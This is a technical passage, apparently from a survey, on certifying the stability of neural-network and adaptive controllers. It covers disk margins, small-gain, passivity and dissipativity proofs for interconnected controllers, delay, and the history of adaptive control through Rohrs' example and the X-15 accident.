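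Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, treat the plant's uncertainty in the same way. In the disk margin's factor (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), they let δ be any system with an L2 gain below the required margin a, which includes gains that change over time or with the size of the signal. This makes the guarantee stronger than a classical disk margin. They then look for a quadratic V and a set of non-negative multipliers such that, for every state and signal,

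(rate of change of V) + Σ (multiplier × constraint) ≤ 0

The sum of the constraints over time can't be negative, so *V* can't grow. For a fixed controller, checking this means solving a linear matrix inequality, which standard software can do. Repeating the calculation with different values of *a* gives the largest margin the method can prove.

Each training iteration starts with a reinforcement learning step that changes the controller to raise its reward. The algorithm then looks for a V and multipliers that certify the new controller. If it finds none, it replaces the controller with a nearby one that has the required margin, a step called projection. Projection is difficult because the unknown V multiplies the unknown controller weights in the inequality. A change of variables removes this problem if the multiplier for the plant's uncertainty stays fixed during the step.

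Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, use a simpler method that separates the stability proof from training. They train the controller first, then check its stability, and retrain if the check fails. The certificate covers only the weights that were checked, so any later learning requires a new check.

### The reward cost of a guaranteed margin

Junnarkar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod, where the controller measured only the position of the rod's tip. They required a disk margin of 0.353, which guarantees 3 dB of gain margin and 20 degrees of phase margin. This requirement is modest, since a disk margin would have to be 0.83 to guarantee the customary 45 degrees. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, two tank controllers would meet the requirement of 0.353 and three would not.

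The reward had a maximum of 4,000, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Controller | Reward | Guaranteed disk margin |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained neural controllers | about 3,000 each | none |
| Neural controller with guarantee | about 2,250 | 0.353 |
| Linear controller with guarantee | about 1,500 | 0.353 |

The guarantee reduced the reward by about a quarter, but the constrained network kept half of the unconstrained networks' lead over the linear controller. The comparison covers only rewards, not the unconstrained controllers' margins or how any of the controllers behaved when the gain or delay changed.

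How much a margin raises the control cost also depends on the plant. On the delayed tank, the controller that met the customary margins even had a slightly lower cost than the one that didn't. A neural controller can be worthwhile even on a simple plant. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that on one unstable plant with a single state and hard actuator limits, a neural controller achieves a lower cost than any linear controller that respects those limits.

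Junnarkar and colleagues trained the cart's controller on a model with a flexible rod and four state variables, but they imposed the margin on a model with a rigid rod and two state variables, to demonstrate design with a simpler model. The guarantee therefore extends to the flexible rod only if a disk margin of 0.353 is large enough to cover the difference between the two models.

A short calculation suggests that the certificate doesn't cover the flexible model. Given its dimensions and the stiffness of steel, the flexible model resonates at about 244 radians per second, where its response is about 30 times as large as the rigid model's. The certificate covers gain factors only between 0.70 and 1.43. The flexible loop can still be stable if the controller's gain is low enough at that frequency, and the rewards suggest that it was. To prove stability, an engineer would have to certify the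 controller on the flexible model.

### Larger regions for nonlinear plants

A stability proof that uses quadratic constraints can fail even when the controller works. For example, the loop dx/dt = 0.5x + u with u = −tanh(x) converges from any starting point between about −1.9 and 1.9. But the constraint on tanh also allows a function that is always zero, and without control the plant is unstable. The proof therefore fails unless the engineer limits it to a range of x in which tanh(x)/x stays above 0.5, so that the control outweighs the unstable term 0.5x. With several nonlinear components, such limits can leave only a small certified region.

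Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, measured how much this matters on a simulated inverted pendulum. They used quadratic constraints only for the uncertainty and checked the known equations directly with branch-and-bound verification. Branch-and-bound verification calculates a guaranteed lower bound on a condition over a box, and splits the box if the bound is too low to show whether the condition holds. Like Hu and colleagues, they used a search for counterexamples to guide the training.

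They certified that the L2 gain from a limited disturbance torque to the pendulum's angle and speed is at most 100. They also certified stability for every input gain between 0.75 and 1.25 times its nominal value. The table gives the area of the certified region, in radians times radians per second.

| Method | L2 gain | Input gain 0.75–1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints throughout | 0.16 | 0.80 |
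| Branch and bound, same controller and same V | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Branch and bound, trained V | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Branch and bound, trained V and controller | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The final regions are 78 and 10 times as large as those from quadratic constraints alone. Most of the improvement came from better verification of an unchanged controller, and training added about 52% and 35%. In the first case, the search found counterexamples once the region grew beyond 13.1, so a perfect verifier could have enlarged the final region by only about 5%. Computing time rose from about two seconds to 32 minutes for the L2 gain and 115 minutes for the input gain.

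The guaranteed margins are still small. With an L2 gain of 100, the small gain theorem guarantees stability only if the other system adds less than 0.01 newton-metres of torque per radian, which is under 2% of what gravity adds near the upright position. The second property allows gain changes of −2.5 to +1.9 dB, less than the 3 dB for the cart.

The certificate also leaves out delay and other phase lag, although it allows for gains that vary over time. The constraint limits the torque error at each instant to a quarter of the command at that instant. A delayed command breaks this limit whenever the present command passes through zero, because the old command is still acting.

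### Policies that are stable by construction

Another approach is to build the policy so that every choice of weights gives a stable loop. Ordinary training then works without projections or searches for counterexamples. *React to Surprises* does this by adding a network to a base controller that already stabilises the plant.

On the tank, the base controller could apply a flow of −2x. A model receives the same flow commands as the tank and predicts the level. The network receives only the difference between the measured and predicted levels, and adds its own flow to the base controller's. That flow enters both the tank and the prediction, so it cancels out of the difference and never affects the network's input. Any network that is stable by itself therefore leaves the tank stable, however high its gain.

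This argument assumes that the model is accurate. Suppose the model omits a prompt counterpart with a gain of 2. When the level is too high, the counterpart drains the tank faster than the model predicts. The measured level is then below the prediction, so a network that corrects the difference adds water. If the model corrects its own prediction at a rate of 2 per second, the level becomes unstable once the network's gain exceeds 4. At a gain of 4, the network exactly cancels the combined effect of the counterpart and the base controller.

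An engineer can guard against this by limiting the network's gain. The omitted counterpart creates a path from the network's output back to its input with an L2 gain of 0.25, so the small gain theorem guarantees stability for any stable network with an L2 gain below 4. *React to Surprises* applies the same principle to a simulated cart and pole with four state variables, where the pole's mass could be from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. The resulting policies were stable across that range and performed about as well as a fixed LQG controller designed for the correct mass. A recurrent network without the guarantee performed well for most masses but became unstable for light poles when the test ran longer than the training.

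Without such a limit, a policy can be stable by construction and still have almost no margin. On Doyle's plant, the policies nearly reached the lowest possible cost and remained stable long after the 100 seconds used in training. But the optimal controller for the settings in that experiment becomes unstable if the loop gain rises by less than 0.1%. A policy with nearly the same cost probably has a similarly small margin.

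Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, give the network more freedom by separating the size of the added action from its direction. An ordinary neural network chooses the direction from the current state. A stable system sets the size, based on the disturbances that a plant model infers from the measurements. When the disturbances die out, the added action does too. The plant must already be stable, either by itself or with a base controller. If the model is wrong, the gain from the inferred disturbances to the size of the action must stay below

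1 / [g(p + 1)]

where g is the gain of the model error and p is the gain of the plant with its base controller. With g = 0.1 and p = 4, for example, the limit is 2.

Without a model, the size of the added action can depend only on the starting state and must fade to zero over time. If the base controller keeps a shared plant stable beside a new counterpart, the added policy can't make it unstable, because the counterpart's behavior doesn't affect the size of the added action. But once the action has faded, the policy can't help with later disturbances.

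Furieri and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated problem with eight state variables, in which two vehicles had to pass through a narrow corridor without colliding. Both versions performed nearly as well as a standard neural policy, even when the vehicles swapped starting areas. However, the guarantee is weaker than a disk margin because it preserves the base controller's stability without adding any margin.

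The approach has also worked on a real quadrotor. In *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, Pries and Ryll (2025) added a network of the kind used in *React to Surprises* to a conventional controller. They trained the network entirely in simulation, then flew the quadrotor on a racing course in strong artificial wind. The combined controller followed the path more accurately than the conventional controller alone or a predictive controller. In simulations with the quadrotor's mass raised by 30%, the combined controller never crashed in 30 runs, while the other two crashed in 7% and 10% of runs.

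The stability proof for the quadrotor covers only the nominal model. Pries and Ryll mention only briefly that if the model is wrong, the network's Lipschitz constant has to stay below some bound. The low crash rates are therefore evidence of robustness that the proof doesn't guarantee.

### Scale and dependence on the model

The proofs with the strongest guarantees cover small plants.

| Work | Plant | State variables | What the guarantee covers |
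|---|---|---|---|
| Junnarkar and colleagues, 2024 | Rod on a cart, simulated | 2 in the proof, 4 in the simulation | Disk margin of 0.353 |
| Junnarkar and colleagues, 2026 | Pendulum, simulated | 2 | Input gain 0.75–1.25, from a stated region |
| *React to Surprises* | Cart and pole, simulated | 4 | Pole mass of 0.14–0.35 kg |
| Detailleur and colleagues | Two-wheeled robot, real | 4 | Nominal model, from a stated region |
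| Furieri and colleagues | Two vehicles, simulated | 8 | Plants that the base controller stabilises, within a limit on model error |
| Pries and Ryll | Quadrotor, real | 13 | Nominal model |

Methods that divide the state space into boxes are the hardest to scale. Cutting each axis into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes for two state variables, 100 million for four and 10²⁶ for thirteen. Branch and bound splits only the boxes that need it, so it can handle more variables before the number of boxes becomes too large. Matrix inequalities scale better, and policies that are stable by construction need no search, which helps to explain why these methods have been used on larger plants.

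Including delay and the other automated systems makes the problem bigger. The pendulum's controller acts every 10 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond delay would add five past commands to the two plant states and two controller states. A disk margin avoids the extra states but cannot fully replace them. Any pure delay, however short, causes more than 20 degrees of lag at a high enough frequency. In a linear loop, this lag is harmless where the loop gain is low, but the cart's certificate uses the same uncertainty limit at every frequency, so it covers no pure delay. The engineer therefore has to put the expected delay into the plant model and use the disk margin for the remaining errors.

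Every certificate is about a model, and the real plant always differs from that model. Adding uncertainty to the proof covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to include. Fitting the model to data helps if the experiments cover the right conditions. For example, the basic method of Hu and colleagues assumes that the engineer can list all the terms in the plant's equations. They also extend the method to allow for errors in the data.

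On a shared plant, good data can still lead to a misleading proof. A model fitted to data recorded while a counterpart with a gain of 2 is running is the leaky tank described earlier, dx/dt = −2x + u, and V = x² proves it stable even with a policy that does nothing. But if the counterpart trips under that policy, the level stays wherever the last disturbance left it. The engineer can avoid the misleading proof by requiring the inequality to hold for every counterpart gain from 0 to 2. The policy that does nothing fails this test because V doesn't fall when the gain is zero. If the counterpart is another learned controller, a range of gains may not describe it, and the proof then needs conditions on both controllers.

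## Proving that several controllers are stable together

Four suppliers could each correctly prove that their own controller stabilises the tank. But each proof would cover only one controller, and the tank would be unstable with all four running and measurements arriving 0.2 seconds late.

One approach is to model every controller together and prove the whole system stable. Huang, Häberle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* that this rarely works on a power grid, because the full model is too large to analyse and vendors and grid operators don't share the information it needs. The alternative is to divide the proof. Each supplier proves a limit on how its own equipment responds to its inputs, and the plant's operator checks that the limits are compatible, without needing to see the designs.

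### Small gain

The simplest limit of this kind is on the L2 gain. By the small gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, a loop of two stable systems with L2 gains γ₁ and γ₂ is stable if

γ₁γ₂ < 1

Suppose the plant and its learned controller together have a gain of 0.8, and another automated system connected to them has a gain of 1.1. The product is 0.88, so a disturbance comes back at no more than 88% of its original size after one trip around the loop, and 77% after two. The original disturbance and all its returns can't add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, times the original.

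If the supplier then retunes the counterpart to a gain of 1.3, the product rises to 1.04 and the proof fails. The loop may still be stable, because the theorem does not include the timing or direction of the response. For example, if both systems are first-order lags with a time constant of one second, a disturbance dies away within a few seconds when the counterpart pushes against it, but doubles every 35 seconds when the counterpart pushes the same way. The gains are the same in both cases, so a test based on gains alone rejects both.

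If one side of the loop has a gain of 0.8, the operator can accept any system with a gain below 1.25 on the other side, provided both are stable on their own. The tank isn't, because a level error never decays without control, so the operator has to treat one controller as part of the plant. The proof then holds only while that controller is running.

With more than two systems, the operator collects the gains, which measure how strongly each system affects each of the others, in a matrix. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) states that the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, must be below one for the proof to hold. If every system affects every other with a gain of 0.3, the spectral radius is 0.9 for four systems and 1.2 for five, so the proof no longer holds when the fifth is added. If the systems form a ring and each affects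 only its two neighbours with that gain, the spectral radius is 0.6 regardless of the ring's size.

### Passivity

A passive system never gives out more energy than it has received and stored. If v is its input, z its output and V its stored energy, then

dV/dt ≤ vz

This "energy" doesn't have to be physical. For the tank, let V = x²/2, with the inflow as input and the level error x as output. The rate of change of V equals x times the inflow, so the tank is passive. A controller that drains 2x is passive too, since its input times its output is 2x², which is never negative.

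Passive parts form a passive system when they are connected in parallel or in a feedback loop. In parallel, both parts receive the same input and their outputs add, so their energy balances also add. In feedback, the energy that one part gives out goes into the other, and the two terms cancel. For linear systems, Huang and colleagues state the resulting theorem that the loop is stable if both parts are passive and one is strictly passive, meaning that it always loses some energy.

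The passivity theorem sets no limit on gain. Without delay, the tank is stable with a hundred controllers of any positive gain, whereas the small gain theorem can't prove stability once a second controller as strong as the first is added. But a passive controller and a passive filter connected in series may not be passive together, because each can add as much as 90 degrees of lag, for a total of up to 180 degrees.

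Delay destroys passivity. For a linear system with one input and one output, passivity means its phase stays within 90 degrees of zero at every frequency. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds more than 90 degrees of phase lag at frequencies above 7.85 radians per second, and any shorter delay does the same at a higher frequency. A sampled controller that holds its command between samples has the same problem.

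One remedy is to measure how far a system is from being passive. The passivity indices ν and ρ extend the energy balance:

dV/dt ≤ vz − νv² − ρz²

A positive index is a surplus and a negative index is a shortage. A loop is stable if ν for one part and ρ for the other add up to more than zero. A tank controller with a gain of 2 has ν = −2, however long its delay, and a tank that leaks at a rate of 3 per second has ρ = 3. The loop is therefore stable with one such controller at any delay. Two such controllers have a combined shortage of 4, which exceeds the tank's surplus of 3, so the proof fails unless the tank leaks faster or another controller that responds promptly supplies the missing damping.

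This test is cautious because it covers every possible delay. When the delay has a known limit, an operator can test gain and phase together. Huang and colleagues explain that a loop of stable linear systems is stable if, at each frequency, either the gains multiply to less than one or the phase lags add up to less than 180 degrees.

For the tank, suppose each supplier guarantees less than 90 degrees of lag below 7.85 radians per second and a gain of at most 2 above that frequency. The tank adds at most 90 degrees of lag, so the phase condition holds at the lower frequencies. At higher frequencies, the tank's gain is below 1/7.85, so the gain condition holds as long as the controllers' gains add up to less than 7.85. The operator can therefore approve three controllers and must refuse the fourth, which is the correct limit. For neural policies, the test is valid only near an operating point.

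### Dissipativity

Dissipativity lets each system have its own kind of energy balance:

dVᵢ/dt ≤ wᵢ(vᵢ, zᵢ)

The function w is the supply rate. Choosing w = vz gives passivity, and w = γ²v² − z² limits the L2 gain to γ. To prove a network stable, the operator looks for positive weights pᵢ that make the weighted sum of the supply rates zero or negative for every signal the connections allow. The weighted sum of the stored energies then can't grow. The network is stable if this sum of energies also keeps falling until the network is at rest.

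If the supply rates are quadratic and the connections are linear, the weighted sum becomes zᵀMz, where z lists all the outputs. The operator then has to check one matrix inequality for the whole network, namely that M has no positive eigenvalue.

For the two systems with gains of 0.8 and 1.1, if the first has a weight of 1, the second's weight must be above 0.8² = 0.64 and below 1/1.1² = 0.83, so 0.7 works. If the second system's gain rises to 1.3, the upper limit falls to 1/1.3² = 0.59 and no weight satisfies both conditions. Dissipativity gives the same answer as the small gain theorem here, but it can also combine a gain limit for one product with a passivity limit for another.

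Dividing the proof this way loses little generality for linear systems. *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM*, a 2014 paper, proves that suitable supply rates exist whenever the network has a quadratic energy function that is a sum of terms, one for each system. But someone has to find those supply rates, and a limit that one supplier can easily meet may be impossible for another to meet.

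*Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems* (2019) notes that in many applications with particular connection patterns, including communication networks and power generators, the matrix inequality holds for any number of systems.

### Building the limits into neural controllers

In a recurrent equilibrium network, a formula converts freely trainable parameters into weights that keep the network's L2 gain below a chosen value.

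Port-Hamiltonian controllers have an energy balance built into their equations:

dξ/dt = (J − R)∇H(ξ) + Gv  
z = Gᵀ∇H(ξ)

Here ξ is the controller's internal state and H is its energy function, which training can adjust. The matrix J moves energy between parts of the state without changing the total, and R removes energy. If R removes energy at a rate of at least εz², the controller is strictly passive and its L2 gain is at most 1/ε.

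Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Neural Port-Hamiltonian Models for Nonlinear Distributed Control*, designed controllers of this kind that stay within their gain limit for any trained weights. Unlike recurrent equilibrium networks, these controllers can have energy functions that aren't quadratic, and connections between units that don't communicate are easy to leave out. However, the controllers need as many outputs as inputs.

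Running such a controller on a computer can destroy its energy balance. If part of the controller should oscillate at 10 radians per second without gaining or losing energy, but the program updates the state every 20 milliseconds with Euler's method, the simplest way to step an equation forward, the oscillation grows by 2% per step and 2.7-fold in a second. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate therefore use an update rule that preserves the energy balance inside the controller. The plant still receives each command late.

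Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, start from the plant instead. They train networks to represent its stored energy V and a supply rate of the form

w = xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀRu

The policy u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx then makes w negative away from the set point if R and SR⁻¹Sᵀ − Q are positive definite. A solver checks the conditions over a stated region.

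The resulting policy stabilises every plant with the same storage function V and supply rate w, including those that differ from the model. For example, V = x²/2 and w = x² + xu + 0.1u² give the policy u = −5x. This policy stabilises the plant dx/dt = x + u and every plant dx/dt = 0.5x + bu with b between 0.56 and 1.44. If a counterpart changes and the plant still has the same V and w, the proof remains valid.

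Wang and colleagues tested the method on an electrical circuit, a pendulum and a flexible rod on a cart, each with a single controller. On the cart, the method's average cost was 361, compared with 3,191 for a policy trained together with a Lyapunov function and 284 for one trained without a guarantee. On the circuit, the policy without a guarantee also had a lower measured cost than the method, 15.0 compared with 19.5, but it did not stabilise the circuit.

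### String stability

A chain of controllers can be stable and still amplify disturbances. Suppose each car in a line of 50 responds only to the car ahead and amplifies that car's speed changes by 5%. There is no feedback loop between the cars, so the line eventually settles if each car does. But a small change at the front is 11 times as large at the back. A chain is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they travel along it.

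Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, extend this idea to other networks. They require a limit on the largest deviation anywhere that doesn't depend on the number of units. To prove it, they give each unit i its own neural Lyapunov function Vᵢ that satisfies

Vᵢ(next step) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ(now) + ψ|dᵢ|

The sum covers the unit itself and its neighbours, and dᵢ is the disturbance acting on the unit. For every unit, the coefficients γᵢⱼ must add up to at most 1 − ε. If a unit has a coefficient of 0.5 for itself and 0.4 for the unit ahead, ε is 0.1. The largest V in the network then shrinks by at least 10% per step, apart from the effect of new disturbances. It can't stay above 10ψ times the largest disturbance, however many units the network has.

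Training starts from an existing policy, penalises departures from it and uses counterexamples as it does for a single controller. The plant model is a neural network, so the inequality includes a margin for the model's error. That margin depends on a known limit on how sharply the real plant can respond.

Zhou and colleagues applied a slow speed disturbance to a simulated platoon of automated and human-driven vehicles and measured the largest amplification from one vehicle to the next. With a disturbance of 4 metres per second, it was 1.001 for the original policy and 0.993 for the certified one. At 7 metres per second, the certified policy stayed at 0.993, but the original policy amplified the disturbance 4.6-fold, a problem that could be seen almost not at all with the smaller disturbance alone.

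They also check only one unit of each kind, because units with the same equations and the same arrangement of neighbours can share a certificate. For ten vehicles, this cut the time for training and verification from 1,773 to 1,108 seconds, and 50 vehicles took no longer than ten. In a separate test, they added five vehicles to a verified group of five and reused the existing certificates. This cut verification from 236 to 61 seconds, but the total time fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds because training took up most of it.

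The speed therefore depends on having many copies of the same equipment. A plant with equipment from ten suppliers needs at least ten separate checks, plus more where the same product has different neighbours. If the equations depend linearly on the parameters and the Lyapunov functions are convex, checking the corners of a parameter range is enough to certify the whole range.

### Certificates for networks with delay

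Delay invalidates these certificates because each unit responds to its neighbours' past states. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, add a condition on recent values of V. A unit's V has to satisfy the inequality only when all the recent values of V, for the unit and its neighbours, are at most p times that unit's present V, where p is slightly larger than one. If any recent value was higher than that, the unit's V is already below the recent peak, and the proof doesn't need it to fall at that moment.

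The verifier now has to check histories as well as states. For an inverter and its two neighbours, with three state variables each, a delay of up to five steps raises the number of variables from 9 to 54. The method therefore checks only histories that the network can reach from a given set of starting conditions. The table compares the computing times for certificates with and without delay.

| Simulated network | No delay: training and verification | Delay of up to 5 steps: verification |
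|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | 50 vehicles, 1,108 s | 50 vehicles, 380 s |
| Drone formation | 20 drones, 1,210 s | 50 drones, 1,106 s |
| Microgrid | 50 inverters, 1,051 s | 50 inverters, 1,961 s |
| Same networks without sharing certificates | no result in 4 hours | no result in 5 hours |

These times are short enough for practical use, but the method with delay proves its inequality by checking points on a grid. With 54 variables, even two points per variable would give 18 quadrillion combinations. The microgrid check can finish in 33 minutes only if the reachable histories are so narrow that most variables need only one point each. An engineer should confirm that they are this narrow before relying on the certificate, and check that the starting conditions include the disturbances expected in service.

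The certified controllers reduced the average error by 23% in the platoon under the milder disturbance, but by less than 0.1% in the drone formation.

The proof also allows delay only in the information that units receive about their neighbours. It assumes that each unit measures its own state and acts on it immediately. In the tank, every controller measures the level late, so this certificate would not apply.

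### Adding and removing units

Networks also change while they are running. In *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks*, Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) use a neural layer to improve the performance of a plant that conventional controllers already stabilise. As in the work of Furieri and colleagues, the layer responds to disturbances that it infers from a plant model, and its total gain must stay below a limit set by the model's error. Here the layer consists of many recurrent equilibrium networks that exchange signals with their neighbours, so one matrix inequality has to limit the gain of the whole network.

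Solving that inequality again after every change would require information from everywhere. Saccani and colleagues replace it with a stricter rule that each unit can apply using only the strength of its own connections. If all connections have a strength of one and the whole layer may have a gain of one, the largest gain that every unit can have is

1/√(d(d + 1))

where d is the largest number of neighbours that any unit has. With three neighbours the limit is 0.289, and with ten it is 0.095. A network can therefore grow without reducing the limit, as long as no unit gets too many neighbours. A rule that uses information about the whole network allowed only slightly more in their six-unit example, 0.295.

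Saccani and colleagues tested the neural layer on a simulated direct-current microgrid with five generating units. When a sixth unit joins and connects to two others, only those three have to recalculate their gains, and no existing network needs retraining. Compared with the conventional controllers alone, the neural layer reduced the peak voltage deviation by 60% after the sixth unit joined and by 56% after another unit left. The researchers don't report computing times, and six units is a small network.

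The main condition is that the conventional controllers keep the plant stable after every change. This condition fails when a fourth controller joins the tank. In the microgrid, conventional controllers designed to be passive guarantee stability. The neural layer preserves that guarantee but can't provide it on its own.

### Who can guarantee a black-box product

All these proofs depend on limits that somebody has to guarantee for each counterpart. Each limit must apply to the equipment as installed, including its delays, filters and sampling, in every operating mode and under disturbances as large as the plant can produce. It must also hold after every software update, because a supplier that raises a counterpart's gain from 1.1 to 1.3 may see nothing wrong in its own tests.

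The supplier is best placed to give the guarantee, since it can analyse the code or build the limit into the controller, and it has to disclose only a number. An operator can make the guarantee a condition of connection, as some grid rules already do. Huang and colleagues cite a requirement from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, that certain converters be passive from 0 to 300 hertz.

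An independent laboratory that can't see the code can only establish a lower bound on a product's L2 gain. If it measures a gain of 1.1, the true gain is at least 1.1, but some untested signal might produce more. Tests can therefore show that a product exceeds its gain limit, but can't prove that it stays within it. For a linear product, a careful frequency sweep is unlikely to miss a much higher gain. A sweep is less reliable for a neural policy, because the policy's gain can rise sharply with the size of the error.

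Some methods compute certificates from recorded data. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, some of these methods give guarantees that hold only with a stated probability, while others give certainty but need a Lipschitz constant, which for a black box perhaps only the supplier knows. The method in *From Dissipativity Property to Data-Driven GAS Certificate of Degree-One Homogeneous Networks* (2025) works without information about how the units are connected, but it covers only systems in which doubling the state doubles the next state.

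If nobody can guarantee the black box's gain limit, the operator can enforce it with a short program between the black box and the plant. The program keeps a running total of γ²v² − z², where v is the measurement and z is the command, and shrinks any command that would make the total negative. The black box and the program together have an L2 gain of at most γ, whatever the black box does. The microgrid's neural layer limits its gain in a similar way, by separating size from direction as Furieri and colleagues do. Shrinking commands can hurt performance, and it is dangerous if the plant needs the black box's full response to stay stable.

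If the network's structure or an outside program enforces the limit, updating the weights can't break it and the operator's proof remains valid. Otherwise, the supplier has to verify the new weights before they go into service.

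## Controllers that keep learning in operation

A controller that updates itself while running can leave the range of gains for which someone proved the loop stable. Control engineers met this problem decades before neural policies, in adaptive control, where a formula adjusts the controller's gains continuously from the measured error. The simplest adaptive controller for the tank applies u = −kx and raises its gain whenever there is an error:

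dk/dt = x²

When there is no delay, the stability proof uses V = x² + (k − c)², where c is any positive constant. V changes at a rate of −2cx², so the level returns to the set point and the gain settles at a finite value.

The gain settles at √(k₀² + x₀²), where k₀ is the starting gain and x₀ the starting error. From a gain of 2, one error of 10 cm leaves the gain at 10.2. If measurements arrive 0.2 seconds late, the tank is unstable at any gain above 7.85. Small errors also add up, because the gain never comes down. By the same formula, 58 separate disturbances of 1 cm take it from 2 to just past 7.85, however long the intervals between them. The proof of convergence is correct, but it does not limit how much stability margin the controller loses before it converges.

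### Rohrs' example

By about 1980, several groups had proved that more general adaptive controllers were stable. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper bound on the plant's number of poles and the exact difference between its numbers of poles and zeros. That difference fixes the plant's phase lag at high frequencies. Knowing both, the designer could keep the phase of the error loop within 90 degrees. The adaptation formula is passive, so the passivity theorem then implied stability at any gain.

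Real plants always have some extra lag at high frequencies. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what a small amount of it does to these controllers. They had presented the first version in 1982. Their plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

where s stands for iω in the frequency response. The designer knows only the first factor. The second is fast and well damped, and close to one at low frequencies. The controller applies u = k_r r − ky to make the output y follow a reference r in the same way as the model 3/(s + 3). With e as the difference between the measured output and the model's output, the gains change at the rates

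dk/dt = ye and dk_r/dt = −re

Without the second factor, k = 1 and k_r = 1.5 would match the model exactly. With it, a fixed-gain loop has the characteristic polynomial s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k. This loop is stable if 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458k, so k must be below 17.0. The simulations started from k = 0.65, which gives a gain margin of 28 dB, enough to satisfy any of the customary requirements.

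A constant disturbance was enough to destroy that margin. Rohrs and colleagues set the reference to zero and added 3 units to the output. The error is then the measured output, so dk/dt = y² and the gain can only rise. The measured output, 3/(1 + 2k), shrinks as the gain rises but never reaches zero. Integrating this rate shows that the gain passes 17 after about 800 seconds. The time to reach that gain is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so with a disturbance of 0.03 it would take about three months, and a day-long commissioning test would not reveal the problem.

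A sine-wave reference at 16.1 radians per second, where the plant's phase lag is 180 degrees, can destabilize the loop quickly. The adaptation formula multiplies two sine waves of the same frequency, which produces a constant term, and integrates that term into a steadily rising gain. Multiplying the gain by the measured signal gives a growing sine wave, which the plant's lag turns into positive feedback. With a reference of 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, the loop went unstable within 20 seconds, while the gains were still well inside the range that is stable when they are fixed. At 8 radians per second, where the lag is 133 degrees, a sine wave in the reference caused no instability, but a disturbance caused slow drift that made the loop unstable after the output had seemed to settle.

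The 1983 version of the paper concluded that these algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 the conclusion was milder, and allowed that an engineer might use them where a known stable backup controller could take over.

### Drift, excitation and bursting

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation, that the reference signal carried too little information. When the reference is constant at 2, the output follows it perfectly for every pair of gains with k_r = k + 0.5, including (1, 1.5), (16, 16.5) and the unstable (20, 20.5). The tracking error is the same for all these pairs, so a small disturbance can push the gains along this line until the loop fails.

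The remedy is persistent excitation. Let w be the list of signals that the adjustable gains multiply, here r and y. The loop is persistently excited if, over every time window of some fixed length T,

∫ wwᵀ dt ≥ αI

for some positive α. This means that no change in the gains can leave the controller's output unaffected for a whole window. A constant reference can determine one gain and a sine wave can determine two. The sine wave also has to be slow enough for the designer's model to hold and large enough to outweigh disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation helps, but warned that the modelling error it lets a controller tolerate may be extremely small.

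A loop that holds its output at the set point barely excites the plant, so it produces almost no information about it. Åström advised monitoring the excitation and, when it is too low, either adding a test signal or switching off the adaptation.

In some adaptive loops, drift leads to repeated bouts of oscillation rather than a runaway. The gains drift during a quiet period until the loop begins to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing excitation, the adaptation brings the gains back, and the loop settles until the next episode. This pattern is called bursting, and an operator who checks the plant between bursts sees a well-behaved loop.

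### The X-15 accident

The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The system was therefore designed to operate with almost no gain margin.

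The approach needed no air data or accurate aerodynamic model, and it worked despite a half-inch coating on one side of the tail. Over 65 flights, pilots came to prefer it to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere. But the gain often missed its target. In thin air the control surfaces had little effect, so the gain rose to its maximum. On the way down the surfaces became effective again, but lost motion in the linkages delayed the drop in gain. During development, the gain also drifted too high when the aircraft was barely moving, and the controls shook briefly when motion resumed, a mild form of bursting.

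More seriously, large commands saturated the electronics and masked the small oscillation that the gain changer used, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

The fatal accident happened on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight's last minutes in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft drifted off heading, and about three minutes later the pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

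Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that switching off the adaptive system would probably have prevented this. They trace the start of the accident to the electrical fault, and think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also stresses the combination of power, control and instrument failures. The adaptive gain was therefore the final cause in a sequence that began with the electrical fault.

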